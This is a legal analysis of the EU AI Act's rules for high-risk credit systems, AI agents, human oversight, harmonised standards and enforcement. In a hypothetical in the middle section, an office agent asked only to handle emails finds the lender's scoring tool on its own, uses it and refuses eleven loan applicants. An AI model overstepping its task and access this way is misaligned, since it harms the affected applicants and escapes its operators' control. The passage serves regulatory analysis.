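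The Commission does not appear to have adopted the final guidelines as of early December 2026. The consultation was due to close on 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. That text will not be binding either, but the Court of Justice might well accept the rule on split systems, because the rule closes the same kind of gap that the Court closed in *SCHUFA*.

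### A, B and C separately and together

The result for the lender depends on whether one classifies each subsystem alone or the whole process:

| Subsystem | Alone | As part of the lender's process |
|---|---|---|
| A extracts data from documents | Probably exempt, as a narrow procedural task | High-risk, because its figures feed the score |
| B scores the applicant | High-risk, and no exception is possible because B does profiling | High-risk |
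| C approves or refuses the loan | Probably high-risk, but a provider could dispute it | High-risk |

The doubt about C comes from the wording of Annex III. For public benefits, the annex lists both evaluating people's eligibility and granting or withdrawing the benefit. For credit, it lists only evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit score. A company that sold C separately could argue that B evaluates the applicant and C only carries out the lender's policy. This argument is weak if the policy leaves C something to judge, such as how much a recent career break should count, but stronger if C only compares the score with a cut-off.

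The argument would not help under the draft guidelines. A, B and C together determine whether someone gets a loan, so they form one high-risk system that includes A.

This treatment of A is hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble. Recital 53 lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and A does that. Organisations usually use the data they structure, so if every tool that feeds an individual decision belongs to the larger system, very few document-reading tools can qualify for the exception.

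One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether a person checks the data before they affect the decision. In several of the Commission's examples of exempt tools, such as the medical summaries and software that transcribes and summarises conversations, an official can check the output. On this reading, A might be exempt if an officer compared each extracted income with the payslip before B used it, although adding a person would not take B out of the high-risk class. If the lender removed that officer, A would become part of the high-risk system.

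This gives the lender only a small incentive to keep the check. At a minute per application, checking 6,000 applications a day would take 17 officers, which is a lot to pay to keep a document reader exempt.

Splitting can still help a provider in two places:

- Pricing: a system that only sets interest rates is outside the credit entry, even if it uses a credit score. A system that scores applicants and sets their rates in one integrated process is inside. Yet a separate pricing system that offered people with low scores a rate of 60% would turn most of them away as effectively as a refusal.
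- Fraud: Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and the Commission applies this even where their output may be used in assessing creditworthiness. Suppose a separate detector wrongly flags a payslip as forged and C refuses the loan. The detector settled the outcome, much as A did with the missing zero.

The Commission does not explain how these two positions fit with its rule on joint outputs. The Commission limits the fraud exemption to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, so the lender could not exempt A just by adding an alarm for forged payslips. But a real fraud detector might stay outside the high-risk class even though it decides, in effect, who is refused a loan.

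### Agents and the companies that supply their parts

The AI Act does not define an AI agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, and the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and counts as a system because it has an interface. An agent is therefore classified like any other AI system, and being an agent makes it neither high-risk nor exempt.

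The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November as a possible subject for its advice.

Nannini and colleagues consider the missing definition deliberate, because a law about functions does not need amending whenever engineers change their designs. In their view, the rules that apply to an agent depend on its field, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects. For example, an accounting agent that extracts data from invoices falls mainly under data protection law, but the same agent becomes high-risk if a company uses it to help assess creditworthiness.

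Somebody then has to take on the provider's duties for the new use. Under Article 25(1), a company becomes a provider if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the lender buys A as a general document reader and connects it to B and C, the lender is the provider of the resulting loan system. The vendor of A has no high-risk duties of its own.

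The lender still needs the vendor's help, which Article 25(4) is meant to secure. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes used or integrated in that system. The agreement specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. For A, it might cover error rates for different payslip layouts, access for testing, and a month's notice before the vendor installs a new version.

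Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence do not need such an agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. If A were open source, the lender would have to measure A's error rate without the developers' help. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists planned guidelines on substantial modification.

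### An office agent that finds a scoring tool

Suppose a software company sells an agent for email, calendars and documents. An employee of the lender asks it to deal with forty emails from loan applicants. The agent searches the lender's network, finds B, sends it the applicants' data and refuses eleven of the applicants. The software company never planned for the agent to use B.

Whether the agent was high-risk from the start depends on how its provider presented it. If a provider markets a system for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the European Commission would treat its intended purpose as including them, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude high-risk uses if the advertising promotes them. An agent sold for "any office task" could therefore be high-risk before anyone uses it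 for loans. This interpretation would make a great many general-purpose agents high-risk, and their providers will probably contest it.

Suppose the company did exclude credit decisions, clearly and in all its materials. If a manager at the lender had told the agent to decide the applications, the lender would have changed the agent's purpose and become its provider under Article 25(1). But the employee only asked it to deal with some emails. Arguably, letting an agent with access to B answer loan applicants changes its purpose, but Article 25 does not clearly cover a change that nobody intended.

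The applicants still have some protection, because B is high-risk no matter what calls it and the lender has its duties as B's deployer. If B's instructions require an officer to check each low score, the eleven refusals breached them.

The agent could also have picked a less suitable tool, such as a marketing model that predicts how customers will respond to offers, and taken a low figure as a sign that the applicant won't repay. The Commission places customer classification for marketing outside the credit entry, as long as it plays no part in assessing creditworthiness. Here it does play a part, but neither provider intended this, so there may formally be no high-risk system.

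### Whether a boundary drawn in advance can hold

Such cases support the objection that the Act sets a system's boundary too early. A provider classifies a system before marketing it, but an agent may assemble its tools for each task as it runs. Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars have already found the Act's assumptions of discrete products, static risks and fixed roles hard to maintain.

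The objection is weaker against C, an agent built for loans. Its purpose makes it high-risk, whichever tools it calls. A new tool might still be a substantial modification, a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The lender would then have to assess C again, though it can reduce this problem by listing in advance the tools C may use and testing C with them.

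Nannini and colleagues go further and say the provider's basic task is to compile a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Nobody can compile one for an agent that may call any tool or service it finds.

Article 25(4) leads to the same result because it requires the lender to have an agreement with the supplier of any tool that is not open source. The lender cannot sign that agreement if C chooses the tool while running and the lender does not know which supplier C will choose. For tools that are not open source, the lender therefore has to restrict C to suppliers with which it already has agreements. This limits the delegation of tool choice to C, but not how many loans C may decide with the approved tools.

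The office agent is a harder case for the Act. If its provider honestly excluded credit decisions, an authority that later re-examined its classification might find no error. The lender could have prevented the incident by denying the agent access to B and the marketing model, but as long as the agent is not high-risk, the Act's high-risk duties do not require the lender to restrict it.

Data protection law covers much of this gap, because whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how the lender made the decision, not on what a provider intended. Nobody examined the eleven applications, so the lender needs one of the article's three exceptions for those refusals, even though it never meant to automate them.

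## Who interprets the EU requirements and checks compliance

How far Article 14 limits delegation depends on how strictly someone with authority interprets the word "effectively". The lender interprets it first. Standards bodies, the Commission and a national authority may then influence or overrule the lender, but only the Court of Justice can settle what the word means.

### The lender's own assessment

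For most Annex III uses, including credit, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. Independent testing organisations (notified bodies) have a role only for biometric systems, according to the preamble to the European Union's July 2026 amendments.

Under internal control, the lender checks that its quality management system meets the Act, that its technical documentation shows agent C to be compliant, and that it built and monitors C as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before C starts deciding applications. C may well comply with the Act, but the lender both interprets the requirements and judges whether C meets them.

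The German engineering association VDE points out in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that the documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. A lender that wants one officer to oversee 1,800 refusals a day therefore has to explain in writing why this is effective, and an inspector can read the explanation later.

### Harmonised standards

The lender can reduce its legal risk by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Following one is voluntary, but it gives the provider a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the system meets the Act. Under the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

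Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first to appear, EN 18286, in July. The Commission published the standard's reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 covers quality management, so it can help the lender follow its own procedures consistently, but it can't help the lender decide how many refusals one officer can oversee.

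Human oversight was originally going to share a standard, prEN 18229-1, with logging and transparency ("prEN" marks a draft). The committee has since split it. Part 1 is now titled simply "Logging" in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, lists three categories of oversight measure. For the lender, they might mean:

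- Retrospective review: staff read a sample of refusals after the letters have gone out.
- Alert-triggered intervention: software flags a doubtful refusal and a reviewer steps in.
- Continuous monitoring: someone watches C's decisions as it makes them.

The categories do not include human approval of every decision. Only the part on remote biometric identification has a heading about preventing unreviewed outputs, which matches the Act's two-person rule. The drafters therefore seem to expect a human on the loop in most cases, as Baum and Laux do.

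Other headings might restrict the lender more. "Overload and conflict" could limit how many files one person handles, and "Testing for automation bias" could require evidence that the officers catch errors. The heading "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" doesn't show whether the lender would need other safeguards when C acts too fast for people, or would be excused from intervening.

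No heading mentions levels of autonomy, but the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, does. Nannini and colleagues, who used the working documents of January 2026, report that it requires a provider to consider a system's autonomy when identifying its risk-related characteristics. C's power to refuse loans on its own would then be a reason to look harder for risks. But the draft leaves acceptable risk levels to the provider, so it is unlikely to cap autonomy.

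According to CEN-CENELEC, the risk management draft also defines the "state of the art" as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. This falls short of Laux and Ruschemeier's request that standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. An experiment showing that reviewers miss most errors may take years to change accepted practice.

### When the standards are due

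Both drafts have been out for public comment. In Germany, the comment period for the oversight draft ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, and the one for the risk-management draft ended on 11 November.

CEN and CENELEC have adopted an exceptional fast track for late standards. If the national bodies approve a draft at the comment stage, the organisations skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A weak clause on oversight could therefore be published unchanged even if a consumer group had made a valid objection to it.

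Nannini and colleagues give the last quarter of 2026 as the target for completion, which now looks optimistic. EN 18286 took about nine months to appear in the Official Journal after its comment period ended. At that pace, the presumption of conformity would be available for oversight in July 2027 and for risk management in August, a few months before the lender's duties begin. If the standards are very late or do not adequately cover fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

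### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 concern which systems are high-risk. The amended Act also requires it to publish guidelines on what the providers and deployers of those systems must do:

| Subject | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, including risk management, human oversight and deployers' duties | None |
| How to combine the high-risk requirements with the product safety laws in Annex I | 1 August 2027 |
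| Monitoring a system after it is on the market, with a template | 2 September 2027 |

The undated guidelines matter most for delegation. One worked example with numbers, such as an officer who has 12 seconds for each refusal, would restrict lenders more than another definition of "effective". Guidelines do not bind courts, but member states must take them into account when they set rules on penalties, so a lender that ignores them takes a risk.

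In the meantime, national authorities have published their own advice. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) suggests that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the checks and governance must be. On this view, the lender could replace some of its reviewers with stricter testing. But the agency plans to update the guide as the European standards develop, so the lender cannot rely on it for long.

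### What an authority can do

The national financial supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority for banks and other regulated lenders. It already inspects their books, though it may know less about AI agents.

The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This arrangement largely excludes financial institutions and employers that only use such a system. If an AI company sells a hiring agent built on its own model, the AI Office would examine whether the design allows oversight, and a national authority would examine whether each employer has appointed enough people to oversee it. Since effective oversight depends on both, either authority could attribute a problem to the part the other supervises. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division of responsibility could delay intervention against agents, and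 that governments struggle to provide the necessary expertise.

Suppose that in 2028 the supervisor finds one officer in charge of C's 1,800 refusals a day. Its main powers under the Act are as follows:

| Power | Against the lender | Before 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and data, and source code if nothing else will do | The supervisor learns how the lender justified having one officer | Only to check duties that already apply |
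| Reclassify a system | It rejects a claim that subsystem A is exempt | No, because the classification rules have not started |
| Order correction or withdrawal | It tells the lender to add reviewers or stop using C | Only for breaches of rules already in force, such as the bans |
| Act against a high-risk system that complies but is still dangerous | It orders more review even though the lender followed a standard | No, for the same reason as reclassification |
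| Impose a fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | Up to €35 million or 7% for banned practices |

The authority's power over compliant systems is the most relevant to delegation, because a lender could have its paperwork in order, follow every relevant standard and still have to restrict C. But the authority must find a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, and a large number of automated decisions is not enough by itself to show one.

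An order can harm the lender more than a fine. Suppose the supervisor requires an officer to read every refusal before it is sent, and gives the lender 15 working days to comply, usually the longest period the Act allows. The lender could hardly hire and train 24 more people in that time. One officer can read 72 refusals a day, enough to handle about 240 applications, so the lender would have to turn away the other 5,760 each day until it found more staff.

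The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The July amendments extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. If the lender is one of these and has a turnover of €100 million, it faces a fine of at most €3 million. At €50,000 a year per reviewer, employing one instead of 25 saves it €1.2 million a year, so the maximum fine would equal only two and a half years of savings.

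### What authorities can enforce now

No authority has been able to fine a lender for breaching Article 14, because the high-risk duties have not started. When they do, they will not apply to a private lender that already uses C until the lender significantly changes C's design.

Data protection authorities can prohibit a lender from processing personal data in a particular way, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2021 Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had not secured its riders' right to human intervention in automated decisions. In 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its software had refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit record.

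Both cases show that authorities will pursue a company over automated decisions even if some of the law's terms are undefined. The cases concerned safeguards that people can claim after a decision, so they do not show how much review an authority would demand beforehand.

### How a case reaches the Court of Justice

The lender can challenge its supervisor's order in a national court. That court may ask the Court of Justice what "effectively" means, and a court whose rulings cannot be appealed generally must do so when the meaning is unclear and matters to the case. The Court's interpretation then binds courts and authorities in every member state. Challenges to AI Office decisions go directly to the EU courts.

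The Court can also interpret the standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin, it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. The lender therefore has to consider how judges might interpret the committee's wording, as well as its technical meaning.

A judgment from the Court takes time. The Court received *SCHUFA* in October 2021 and decided it in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. If a dispute started in 2028, the Court might give its first judgment on Article 14 around 2030. Until then, C could refuse more than half a million people a year.

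### Whether standards will reduce oversight to paperwork

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers' wide discretion and industry's part in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. A company that sells agents has an interest in a standard it can satisfy with an override button, a training course and a log. Once the Official Journal lists such a standard, everyone who follows it benefits from the presumption of conformity. The Commission wrote in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who examined how open and inclusive the standard-setting process is, that manufacturers relying on such standards "are automatically deemed compliant".

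Industry does not have the final say, however, because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard after publication and lists it only if it accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission also received the risk management draft before the public did, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard. The oversight draft's headings on overload and automation bias suggest that it is more than a checklist, although its wording could still be weak.

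The other reply is that guidance and courts have closed such gaps before. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice stopped companies from avoiding the GDPR by dividing a decision between them, and the draft classification guidelines take a similar approach to AI systems that have been split up. The word "effectively" also allows the Court to reject oversight that never catches an error.

But the SCHUFA precedent offers limited reassurance. SCHUFA had no harmonised standard to rely on, whereas a lender that follows one starts with a legal presumption that it complies. The person who brought that case could also rely on a personal right under the GDPR. The AI Act lets a loan applicant complain to the market surveillance authority, but gives them no personal right to effective oversight. Lenders have good reason to challenge a strict interpretation in court, but no reason to challenge a lenient standard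 that the supervisor accepts.

Consumer associations may fill part of this gap. Under a provision of the AI Act that has applied since 27 July 2026, they can enforce the Act through collective lawsuits. Once the high-risk duties begin, an association could sue a lender whose officers followed the standard but missed nearly every wrongful refusal. It could also ask the national court to refer the meaning of "effectively" to the Court of Justice.
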